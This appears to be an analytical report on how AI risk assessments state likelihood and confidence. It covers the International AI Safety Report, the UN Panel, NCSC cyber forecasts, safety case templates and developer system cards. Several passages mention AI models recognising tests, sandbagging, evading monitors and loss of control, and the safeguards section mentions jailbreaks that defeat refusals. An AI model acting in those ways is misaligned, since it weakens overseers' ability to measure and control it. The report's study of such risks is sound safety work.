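|---|---|
| On AI progress to 2030: "There is little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely" | None, only that agreement is low |
| On jobs: "General-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" | Presumably above 50%, but with no date and no defined band |
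| On AI systems escaping human control: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | Close to 100%, because there is no qualifier |

"Likely" would mean at least 66% on the IPCC scale and 55–75% on the British yardstick, but Bengio and colleagues adopt neither.

The finding about control matters most for safety, and Bengio and colleagues state it without a confidence qualifier. IPCC authors may leave out the qualifier only when a finding has overwhelming support. Yet Bengio and colleagues go on to say that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected. Their finding therefore relies partly on tests that they think could miss such capabilities. Grading their confidence would have required them to decide how much weight to give this concern.

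The word "could" is even less precise. At the start of the section on 2030, Bengio and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by then. Later in the section, they write that it could grow about 3,000-fold if it keeps growing fivefold each year. These figures differ by a factor of 24, yet both statements can be true because "could" doesn't specify a probability. A reader can't tell which figure the writers expect.

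The assessments also give some ranges without saying how probable they are. Studies of language models suggest that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, though the factor could be anywhere from two to six. Over four years, that range compounds to a reduction of 16 to about 1,300 times. Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the upper end of current estimates could bring a reduction of 10 to 100 times by 2030, but those figures correspond to the lower half of the range. A regulator who relied on the 10 to 100 figure could be badly unprepared for the upper end.

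### Scenarios to 2030

For the longer term, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, AI systems in 2030 are about as capable as in 2025. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) call all four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* plausible and decline to give probabilities for them. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. Leaving out probabilities may not have been the original plan, since OECD (2025) notes from an expert group meeting include a proposal to "assess the relative likelihood of each scenario" in what appears to be the same project.

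The IPCC would not have given probabilities at such low confidence either, but it would have rated the evidence and agreement for each scenario. "Plausible" can describe both a scenario that most experts expect and one that a few of them won't rule out.

The word carries a little information. Suppose it means that no scenario is "extremely unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, so each has a probability of at least 5%. If the four scenarios cover every possible outcome, none can have a probability above 85%. A government would learn that it shouldn't plan for only one future, but it couldn't tell whether the chance of acceleration was 6% or 80%, which would justify very different budgets.

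The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* follows a similar approach, with five scenarios grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

Bengio and colleagues report other people's probability estimates. In one pilot study, researchers asked how likely AI was to soon advance as much in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. When the question assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimate rose to 18%. These figures are much more informative than "plausible". The IPCC term "unlikely" would have hidden the 2.5-fold difference between the groups, because it covers both 8% and 20%. Bengio and colleagues don't say which group they find more credible.

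### The UN Panel's preliminary report

The United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, came out in July 2026. None of its four chapters defines a scale of likelihood or confidence.

According to the executive summary, the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". This wording is compatible with any probability above zero, so people who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million or at 90% could both accept it.

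The chapter on evidence gaps lists seven areas in which the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The reasons for doubt differ, which a reader might miss by translating this phrase as low confidence.

| Area | What the Panel reports | The kind of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop bioengineered agents, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood | The direction is known, but not the size |
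| Productivity | Forecasts diverge because they assume different rates of adoption and creation of new tasks | Experts disagree about the right model |
| Governance measures | Evidence that they work in practice is thin | Few people have studied the question |

On the IPCC's scale, the last area would probably count as having limited evidence and the one before it as having low agreement. The distinction is useful to governments because they can fund studies to fill a gap in the evidence but can't as easily settle a dispute about models.

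The UN Panel's treatment of employment shows what can go wrong without confidence grades. The Panel cites a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It presents the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues also cite American research that found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment. The difference may therefore be between young workers and the whole workforce rather than between the two countries. The Panel later says that current research supports no clear conclusion about the labour market. If it had graded its confidence in the institutional explanation, it might have noticed how little evidence there was for it.

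Numerical forecasts can also be unclear about what they measure. The Panel reports that forecasts of AI's economic effects range from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also gives a median expert forecast of 1.2% a year by 2030 for the United States. The main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as productivity growth, which would include every other source of improvement. Adding a likelihood term would not have fixed this, because the Panel first needs to say which quantity it means.

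According to the same footnote, most of the disagreement among experts was about what would happen within a given scenario of AI progress, and little came from differences between scenarios. So even if the OECD had given each of its four scenarios a probability, governments would still face most of the uncertainty about growth.

Small differences in the rate of progress also matter more than the Panel's wording suggests. The Panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months, and that AI agents will "soon" manage tasks that take people days or weeks. Bengio and colleagues put the length of such tasks at about 30 minutes for an 80% success rate. From there, four years of growth would lead to tasks of about 58 hours if the length doubled every seven months, or about 2,000 hours, a full working year, if it doubled every four.

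The Panel plans to update its assessment over time and to publish briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance. Its listed next steps do not include a common scale for uncertainty.

### British assessments of AI and cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, used the UK probability yardstick in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). The NCSC says its analysts use the yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction".

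A fixed scale lets readers check whether judgements are consistent. The NCSC sees a "remote chance" that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It concludes that there will "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that are more vulnerable. On the commonly published yardstick, these terms mean 0–5% and 95–100%, so the two judgements are fully consistent.

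The NCSC also judges that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks is "unlikely to 2027", which means a probability of 25–35%. A chance of about three in ten is a good reason for a power company to prepare, but an official might take "unlikely" to mean that the possibility can wait. The NCSC's next sentence makes that misreading easier because it says without any qualifier that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", when a 30% chance of full automation means only that they probably will.

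The yardstick sets the probability, but the event is unclear because the NCSC doesn't define "advanced" or say whether "to 2027" includes that year. In July 2026 the United Nations Panel reported that AI models had autonomously found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and that one model had turned publicly disclosed flaws in Linux into reliable means of taking control of a computer. These are parts of an attack, and whether a later incident counts as the attack described in the forecast will depend on how that attack is defined. Even a clear case wouldn't show that the NCSC was wrong, since events with a 30% chance do happen. Readers could judge its use of "unlikely" only over many forecasts, where about three in ten unrelated developments described that way should occur.

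The NCSC also sees a "realistic possibility" (a 40–50% chance) that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag" in cyber security or no change to it. It doesn't say how probable that condition is. If the condition had a 50% chance of holding, and the systems would otherwise be no more vulnerable, the overall probability would be 20–25%, and a minister who forgot the condition would overestimate the risk by a factor of two.

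The NCSC also states that "technical surprise is likely", which on its yardstick means 55–75%. Most of its judgements could still hold after a surprise, because a sudden advance in AI would only strengthen the claim that AI will make attacks more effective. But a surprise could easily overturn its judgement about fully automated attacks. An analytical confidence rating could record this difference, but the NCSC gives none alongside its probability terms.

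Some claims in these assessments receive high probabilities because they are easy to satisfy. Five of the seven yardstick terms in the key judgements of May 2025 are "almost certainly". One of the five applies to the claim that AI will continue to make "elements of cyber intrusion operations more effective and efficient", which almost any improvement would make true. In January 2024 the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That period has ended, but checking the judgement would require estimating how many attacks there would have been without AI, as well as counting those that occurred.

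Readers also can't see all the reasons behind an NCSC judgement, because its sources include classified intelligence. The international assessments cite hundreds of studies that anyone can look up, but rarely state how strongly those studies support a conclusion.

### Whether AI panels should adopt an IPCC-style scale

Bengio and colleagues write that governments wanted their assessment because a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". This is a good argument for a scale, because institutions can't take likelihood into account if the assessment describes only how severe a risk would be.

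A scale would also make assessments easier to compare. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems could not cause a loss of control. Five months later the UN Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. The two groups may have meant different things, but because Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other, a reader might wonder whether the evidence had changed. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, whereas a single agent that ignores its instructions might satisfy the Panel's wording. This difference would be harder to leave unclear if authors had to attach each confidence term to a defined event.

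Numerical forecasts can also be checked against results. Bengio and colleagues report an expert forecast that gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath mathematics test. According to the UN Panel, the best score on FrontierMath had already reached 88% in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the Panel's figure covers a set that includes harder problems, but it suggests that the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Bengio and colleagues also write that models "could reach research-level performance" across specialised sciences in the next few years, "although forecasts remain uncertain". This statement gives no probability, so no result could show that it was too cautious or too bold.

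The main argument against a scale is that the evidence is too thin to support one. Hobbs and colleagues' experts didn't trust their own predictions, and a term such as "likely" could have made their guesses look like measurements. This is a strong objection to requiring a likelihood term for every finding, but a much weaker one to the IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement, which exist for findings that can't support a probability. AI panels already make similar judgements informally when they call evidence "robust" or "mixed".

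For loss of control, for example, Bengio and colleagues could have written:

- "Current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control (medium confidence, because models may recognise tests)."
- "Whether today's capabilities will develop into a loss of control risk: limited evidence, low agreement."

These grades are illustrative, and Bengio and colleagues might choose others. The second statement expresses roughly what they concluded in prose, but an official could quickly compare it with the statements about cyberattacks or employment. It still gives no probability. Bengio and colleagues list a lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the evidence gaps on loss of control.

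The NCSC's practice suggests that analysts can sometimes give probabilities without high confidence, based on expert judgement. This is easier for a question about the next two years than for one about AI progress to 2030. It also means that "likely" rests on a different standard of evidence when an intelligence analyst uses it than when a climate scientist does, and it covers a different probability range. A panel that adopted a scale would need to say which practice it was following. If it published expert judgements, it could label them and keep them separate from findings that the research directly supports.

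Fast change is another objection to grading, but ungraded sentences go out of date just as quickly, and readers have more trouble noticing. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and a grade based on it could be out of date within months. Hobbs and colleagues based their scenarios on information available up to October 2025. In July 2026 the UN Panel reported that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating, which should make an early stall less probable but doesn't rule out a later one. Because the scenarios had no probabilities or grades, nobody can say how far the assessment has moved. A panel that publishes frequent updates could show a change from "low confidence" to "medium confidence" in a single line, as long as it dated each grade and stated the period it covered.

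Negotiation might also distort the grades, since governments have argued over the IPCC's calibrated terms. The existing AI assessments are less exposed to this risk. An independent writing team controls the text of the International AI Safety Report, and the government nominees on its advisory panel give only technical feedback. The UN Panel also had full discretion over its text, and its members serve in a personal capacity.

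The 40 members of the UN Panel have to reach a broad consensus, but none has to endorse every point. A grade of "medium confidence" could mean that all 40 were moderately sure, or that half were very sure and half had serious doubts. The Panel could avoid this ambiguity by asking members to grade each major finding privately before they discuss it, as the IPCC's guidance suggests for estimates, and then publishing the spread of grades. This would take extra time, but it would serve the Panel's mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus.

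## Confidence in government safety case templates and guidance

Unlike panels that assess AI as a whole, developers have to decide whether to release a particular model. AISI has helped write templates and guidance on how they can argue that a model is safe enough. Two of these documents work through an argument step by step, one that a model is unable to help attackers and the other that a model's safeguards stop it from helping them. Both discuss their weaknesses, but neither attaches a grade such as "high confidence" to its claims.

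### From a broad claim to a test score

Barrett and colleagues put numbers on the inability argument from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint work of AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Barrett and colleagues examined the argument's branch on novel attacks. The longer branch covers conventional attacks, starting from a claim about the world and ending at a test score.

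| Claim | Support | A doubt that Goemans and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| The system poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks | Analysis of the easiest ways it could help attackers | Some methods of attack may be secret for national security reasons |
| It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Low scores on two sets of hacking exercises | Evaluators may choose exercises that the system does badly on |
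| The exercises and pass marks represent real attacks | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert opinion | Combined scores may not capture the full breadth of real ability |
| The evaluators drew out the system's full ability | Extra training on the task, and independent review of the records | Well-resourced attackers may have better training data |
| The system did not underperform on purpose | Extra training on the task, and the trend across earlier models | Extra training may fail to bring out a hidden ability |

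Two kinds of step connect these claims. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when the developer divides cyber risk into separate ways of causing harm. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, as when "the model cannot help attack a power station" becomes "the model scores badly on hacking exercises". Most of the doubt comes from substitution, because a test can fail to represent the real attack in many ways, while a decomposition can at worst leave something out.

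Each step depends on a side-claim, and Goemans and colleagues leave several side-claims as assumptions without evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, which is true by definition. Another is that weak testing methods and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways in which a test could understate a system's ability, which could easily be false. The template labels both in the same way, so readers have to work out which assumptions could fail.

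### How sure the template's claims are

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are binary, which implies that a claim with enough evidence is 100% true. They expect real developers to have varying levels of confidence, and suggest that future work could assign a probability to each claim and carry it through the argument. Barrett and colleagues later did this for the novel-attack branch.

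The template's top claim also doesn't include a number. Goemans and colleagues chose the phrase "unacceptable risk" because they think nobody can yet reliably check a frontier model against a numerical risk threshold. They accept that the phrase leaves a lot of room for interpretation but consider it the most honest option. This is a reasonable argument against putting a number on the risk, but not against stating how well the evidence supports each step.

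Without a scale, likelihood words in the text have no fixed meaning. Goemans and colleagues judged in 2024 that frontier models were "very unlikely" to be capable of deliberate underperformance. A summary on the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* page says that a system unable to do the easiest harmful tasks is "very likely" to be unable to do harder ones. On the IPCC scale, these phrases would mean at most 10% and at least 90%. The UK probability yardstick uses "highly unlikely" and "highly likely" instead.

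On the same page, the AI Security Institute says that confidence in the inability argument should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger protection. Small errors in the tests or in the choice of pass mark then matter more, as does the possibility of sandbagging.

Suppose apprentices solve 30 of 100 hacking exercises, and the developer uses that score as its threshold. The claim "scored below the apprentice level" is true of a model that solves 5 exercises and of one that solves 28. But if better tools raised scores by a tenth, the second model would solve about 31 and cross the threshold, while the first would need a sixfold increase to reach it. A board that sees only the claim can't tell the two models apart, even though the evaluators have the scores.

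The AI Security Institute says that for more capable systems, developers will need more complex arguments to reach "a sufficient degree of confidence". It doesn't say what degree is sufficient or how a developer would show that it had reached it.

A reader can learn a good deal from the template about where the argument could fail, but very little about how likely it is to fail there. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on the relative importance of defeaters, so that developers know which weaknesses to fix first.

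### "Conservative" estimates of misuse risk

Once tests show that a model could help attackers, the inability argument no longer works, and the developer has to argue that refusals, filters and account bans keep the risk down. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make such an argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, with AISI staff among the co-authors. They convert a developer's qualitative risk levels into quantities, and their top claim is that the expected harm the model adds is below a numerical threshold T, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year.

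To estimate that harm, the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards. The developer records how long they need to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Threat experts estimate how much time real attackers would invest and how their chance of success grows with time. Safeguards slow attackers down, so fewer of them get far enough to succeed. For any situation, the yearly risk is

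R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers invest. The integral is therefore an attacker's average chance of success. The added risk is R with the safeguarded model available minus R without it.

Clymer and colleagues deal with uncertainty mainly by asking that each estimate be "conservative", meaning that it errs towards overstating the risk. They say that some of the assumptions behind the formula are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. They don't say how far a conservative estimate should be from the best estimate, though that distance can decide the result.

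Suppose experts expect 20 attempts a year, damage of $100 million per success, and an average chance of success of 0.5% without the model and 0.8% with it. The added risk is

20 × $100 million × 0.003 = $6 million a year

If T is $10 million and the estimated added risk is $6 million, the developer can release the model. If the experts cautiously double their estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the difference in success rates, the added risk becomes $48 million and the developer can't release it. "Conservative" could describe either set of estimates, since a reader doesn't know whether the $6 million was already cautious.

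Using a cautious estimate for each input also doesn't guarantee that the overall estimate is cautious. If the experts are 90% sure that each of the three figures is high enough, the probability that all three are could be as low as 70%, because the three 10% chances of error can add up to 30%. A safety case could avoid this ambiguity by giving both the best estimate and the cautious one, and stating how confident the experts are that the true value is no worse than the cautious estimate.

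Expert judgement is also the only support listed for several important claims, including that the test requests represent what attackers would ask and that the formula's inputs are conservative. Other claims rely on words like "implausible" and "unlikely". For example, Clymer and colleagues consider it unlikely that a model would have misaligned goals compatible with helping novices cause large-scale harm. The argument doesn't define these words on a scale or set a minimum level of confidence for the experts.

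One part of the argument handles doubt better because it gives a margin that readers can judge. In a simulation, the risk passes the threshold about three months after someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a simple method of getting the model to answer any request. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so the response could take twice as long as planned and still be in time. However, the three-month estimate depends on the simulation's inputs, and Clymer and colleagues leave harms that attackers could cause within days as an open problem.

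They expect evaluations of this kind to be "highly uncertain in practice" and call their formula a toy model. They also warn that very cautious estimates could burden companies with false alarms. A developer has an obvious reason to prefer less caution, so it would be better for someone else to decide how cautious the estimates should be.

AISI's general advice leaves a similar choice open. The last of the five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* page is to decide whether the evidence and the plan for regular reassessment are sufficient. The page recommends that third parties review the developer's reasons but gives no scale for sufficiency. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* page proposes making the decision more transparent by setting thresholds on measurements of how well safeguards work. Developers can use a threshold to judge whether a measurement is good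 enough, but they still need to know how far to trust the measurement.

### Rigour that rises with the stakes

Older industries partly solve this problem by fixing the required rigour before anyone sees the results. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), describes the general expectation that more critical, novel and uncertain systems need more detailed arguments and evidence. The international standard ISO 26262 formalises this for carmakers through its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels.

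Feakins and colleagues explain how safety integrity levels work. Engineers first assess the risk, which determines the target level, and then work out how much the risk has to fall and how to achieve that. If an unprotected machine would injure someone once in ten years and the regulator accepts one injury in 10,000 years, the protective system has to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. A standard can require stronger evidence for this reduction than for a tenfold one.

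Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels both call for stronger protection as models become more dangerous. Feakins and colleagues consider them a possible counterpart to integrity levels, but point out that integrity levels usually rest on industry standards, while the AI levels rest on voluntary commitments. Frontier AI also has no settled list of the hazards that a safety case should cover. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they should become stronger as models improve. Without such agreement, nobody can say what evidence a "factor of 1,000" would require.

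Another difficulty is that safety engineers define risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. Every such model would then need the highest level, and the levels would no longer distinguish between models. Feakins and colleagues turn to a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop reducing a risk when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But to apply this principle, a company needs to estimate how much each extra safeguard would reduce the risk, and developers find that hard to do.

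Integrity levels are not a proven solution, since safety engineers have had reservations about them for decades. But AI guidance could, without any new measurements, copy the practice of specifying the required evidence in advance.

### What the 2026 proposals say about confidence

Feakins and colleagues, who criticise AI safety cases for departing from established practice, list confidence assessments among the characteristic features of safety cases. Their diagram notation includes an "assurance claim point", a mark showing that a claim comes with a statement of confidence, but they say little about grading confidence and don't propose a scale for these statements.

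One of their criticisms bears on confidence, however. In the cyber inability template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, such as monitoring arrangements, with no argument in between, so a reviewer who doubts the claim has no more specific claim to question. When Barrett and colleagues filled in the missing argument, they found that some of its seven parts were much weaker than others, a difference that a confidence grade for the original claim would have hidden.

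In January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues at Australia's national science agency published a broader set of reusable templates in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence that safety cases use. When they quantify confidence, they use a statistical confidence level, as in a claim that a system's error rate is no higher than a human's "at 95% confidence".

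In a case study by Lee and colleagues, a government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for public contracts with an AI model. The top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency between reviewers was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the AI. Lee and colleagues report with 95% confidence that the result is within a tolerance of 5%. That 95% applies only to the inconsistency result, but it could easily be mistaken for confidence in the top claim.

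Under their template, the tolerance should apply to the difference between the two processes, which was −0.2 percentage points, but in the case study they apply it to the new pair's own inconsistency of 2.8%. A pair with an inconsistency of 4.5% would also have been within the tolerance, even though that is 1.5 times the figure for two humans. The 95% figure therefore supports the claim that inconsistency is below 5%, not that the AI is no worse than the reviewer it replaced.

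Statistical confidence also applies to only some of the arguments in the framework. Lee and colleagues describe five kinds of reasoning, including deduction from a system's design, generalisation from tests, and analogy with a similar system that has worked safely. They say a mature safety case should bound uncertainty both within and across these kinds of reasoning, but they leave the method for carrying uncertainty from one kind to another to future research. A developer with a 95% confidence level for a test result and a plausible analogy for everything else would have no way to combine them.

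### Whether each step should have a grade

Grading each step is mainly useful because it directs attention to the weakest one. Suppose reviewers of the cyber inability argument had high confidence in the accuracy of the scores, medium confidence in the choice of pass mark, and low confidence that the model was not sandbagging. A board that saw these grades would know to ask about sandbagging before paying for more hacking exercises. The current template mentions all three issues but doesn't show which matters most.

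Grades are much less useful if assessors understand them differently. One assessor might call a claim "high confidence" at 80%, while another requires 95%. If an argument needs seven independent claims to hold and each is graded "high confidence", confidence in the whole argument is 21% by the first assessor's standard and 70% by the second's.

Publishing a probability for each grade would reduce the problem, though assessors could still disagree about whether a claim reaches 90%. It might be better to define grades by conditions that anyone can check. For the claim that evaluators drew out a model's full ability, "high" could require that a second team had tested the model independently and that its best score was less than half the pass mark. Assessors would then mostly agree on the grade. But nobody has shown that claims meeting these conditions are more often true, so the conditions would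 still need testing against what happens after release.

Combining the grades is harder. Suppose a regulator defines "high" as at least 90%, "medium" as 70% to just under 90%, and "low" as anything below 70%. An argument needs seven parts, and each is graded "high".

| Confidence in each part | Guaranteed confidence in the whole | Grade for that figure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | Low |
| 97% | 79% | Medium |
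| 99% | 93% | High |

The guaranteed minimum confidence in the top claim is 1 minus the sum of the doubts about the claims supporting it. Seven "high" grades could therefore support any grade for the top claim, even though everyone agrees on what "high" means.

The grade of the weakest necessary part is only an upper limit on the grade of the whole argument. If one necessary part is "low", the top claim is "low" too, however good the rest is. Treating this limit as the overall grade would produce "high" in all three rows, which is too generous in the first two.

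Separate arguments for the same claim need a different rule, since two independent arguments, each "medium" at 80%, give 96% together, which is "high". The grades don't show whether the arguments are independent, so assessors have to judge that as well.

This arithmetic does not apply if a grade describes the quality of the evidence instead of the probability of the claim. For example, records of emergency drills might show beyond doubt that staff take a model offline in time in only 80% of cases. The evidence would deserve a "high" even though the shutdown would fail one time in five. A template that uses grades should define whether they describe evidence or probability, and could reasonably include a separate grade for each.

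Step-by-step grades are therefore more useful for stopping a release than for justifying one. A "low" on a necessary step is enough reason to require more work from the developer, and a regulator could adopt that rule now. Grading every step "high" doesn't establish that the system is safe enough, so whoever approves the release still has to judge the argument as a whole and say how confident they are in it.

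## How developers and outside evaluators word their conclusions

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests and what the company concluded from them. Some companies also publish risk reports that cover all their models at once. These documents mostly use a few short phrases to state their conclusions. A risk is "very low", a model "does not cross" a threshold, or the company "cannot rule out" a capability.

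### From "very low" to "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic grades "alignment risk", the risk that its Claude models cause serious harm through misaligned actions (those that go against their developers' intentions). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first grade in a practice report on the models of summer 2025. Later grades appeared in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and in system cards, including those for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

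| Date | Model | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
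| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |

Neither the summary of the Opus 5 card nor its section on alignment risk gives a probability for "very low". The closest thing to a definition is in the 2025 report, quoted in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The 2025 report uses "very low but not negligible" to mean that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but it doesn't define "significant risk".

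The comparisons are more informative because they show that the risk rose in April 2026, although the grade stayed the same. But they don't show by how much. If "very low" meant anything up to 1%, the risk could rise from 0.01% to 0.9% without changing the grade, while a much smaller rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change it to "low".

Anthropic itself has confused the grades "low" and "very low". The summary of its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed section. Seven weeks later, the company deliberately raised the grade to "low".

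### Does the grade describe risk or confidence?

In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as "very low" and separately stated that the model's ability to act covertly did not lower its confidence in the assessment compared with earlier models. It did not say how high that confidence was.

The same section suggests that Anthropic's confidence may not have been very high. Opus 5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic thought it "unlikely" that this had significantly undermined its conclusions. On the IPCC scale, "unlikely" allows a probability of up to a third. Anthropic presumably meant a smaller probability, but it doesn't define the word.

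In September, Anthropic changed its grade from "very low" to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5.1's test results do not explain the change. The model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's automated behaviour audit but better than Mythos 5, which the company had also graded "very low". Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at completing side tasks without detection, but Anthropic called this only weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

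Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the change as a higher estimate of the risk. That is compatible with Anthropic's explanation, because more doubt about an assessment can raise the risk itself. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% if its understanding of the model is right and 10% if it is wrong. With a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall risk is about 0.2%. If incidents elsewhere raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk becomes

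0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.1%

The risk is now more than five times as high, though the company has observed nothing new about its own model. A board needs better tests in this case, but it would need a better model if there were evidence that the model behaved worse. The word "low" fits both cases, so a board can't use it to decide which response is needed.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently when it assessed the risk that AI systems automate research and development. According to Webull, the company rated this risk as low in August but said it was less confident than in previous reports, because models had begun to reach the top of its most concrete tests. So weaker evidence changed the grade for one risk and only the stated confidence for another. Either practice is defensible, but a reader comparing the two grades needs to know which one the authors followed.

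Undefined words are also hard to combine. The August Risk Report splits alignment risk into several parts and grades most of them in words. For severe faults that appear only in some contexts, Anthropic rates both the expected harm and the chance of failing to prevent it as low. Multiplying the two ratings gives one in 100 if each "low" stands for a factor of one in ten, but one in 10,000 if each stands for one in 100.

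### Treating a model as dangerous

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels for dangerous capabilities, High and the more severe Critical. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" its three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards rather than a claim that the model has reached that level. OpenAI could reasonably make that decision whether it thought the chance that the model had reached High was 10% or 95%.

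Anthropic worded its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons the same way. It found it hard to say "with full confidence" whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. It noted that Opus 5 was more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as having this ability, and it applied the same protections.

A precautionary classification lets a company protect the public without first settling a difficult question, but people may later remember the precaution as a finding. In July, OpenAI was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, as High in cybersecurity. A month later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed Sol among models that the company had "assessed at" that level. OpenAI may have gathered more evidence in between, but the change of verb isn't evidence that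 it did.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI changed its wording about Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, twice in 25 days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains the second of the three statements, and *Path to Astra* (2026) contains the third. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

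| Date in 2026 | Wording | What it implies about the probability that Astra is Critical |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | The upper probability is above some unstated level |
| 18 August | "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold | Some evidence points towards Critical |
| 1 September | "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold | Above 50%, and presumably well above |

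The August phrase concerns only the upper end of a probability interval. If OpenAI considers a capability ruled out once its probability is below 5%, the phrase means that the company could not defend an upper limit of 5%. If the threshold is 0.1%, readers learn much less from the phrase. The phrase sets no lower limit, so it would have been true whether OpenAI's experts had put the chance at 6% or 95%. A company that had run no tests could also truthfully use it.

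Even so, the phrase can be enough to justify safeguards. Suppose stricter controls cost $20 million in delays and would prevent $1 billion in expected damage if the model is Critical. The controls are worth the cost if the probability that the model is Critical is above 2%. A company that can't defend a figure below 2% therefore has reason to adopt them, even if it doesn't know whether the true figure is 5% or 90%.

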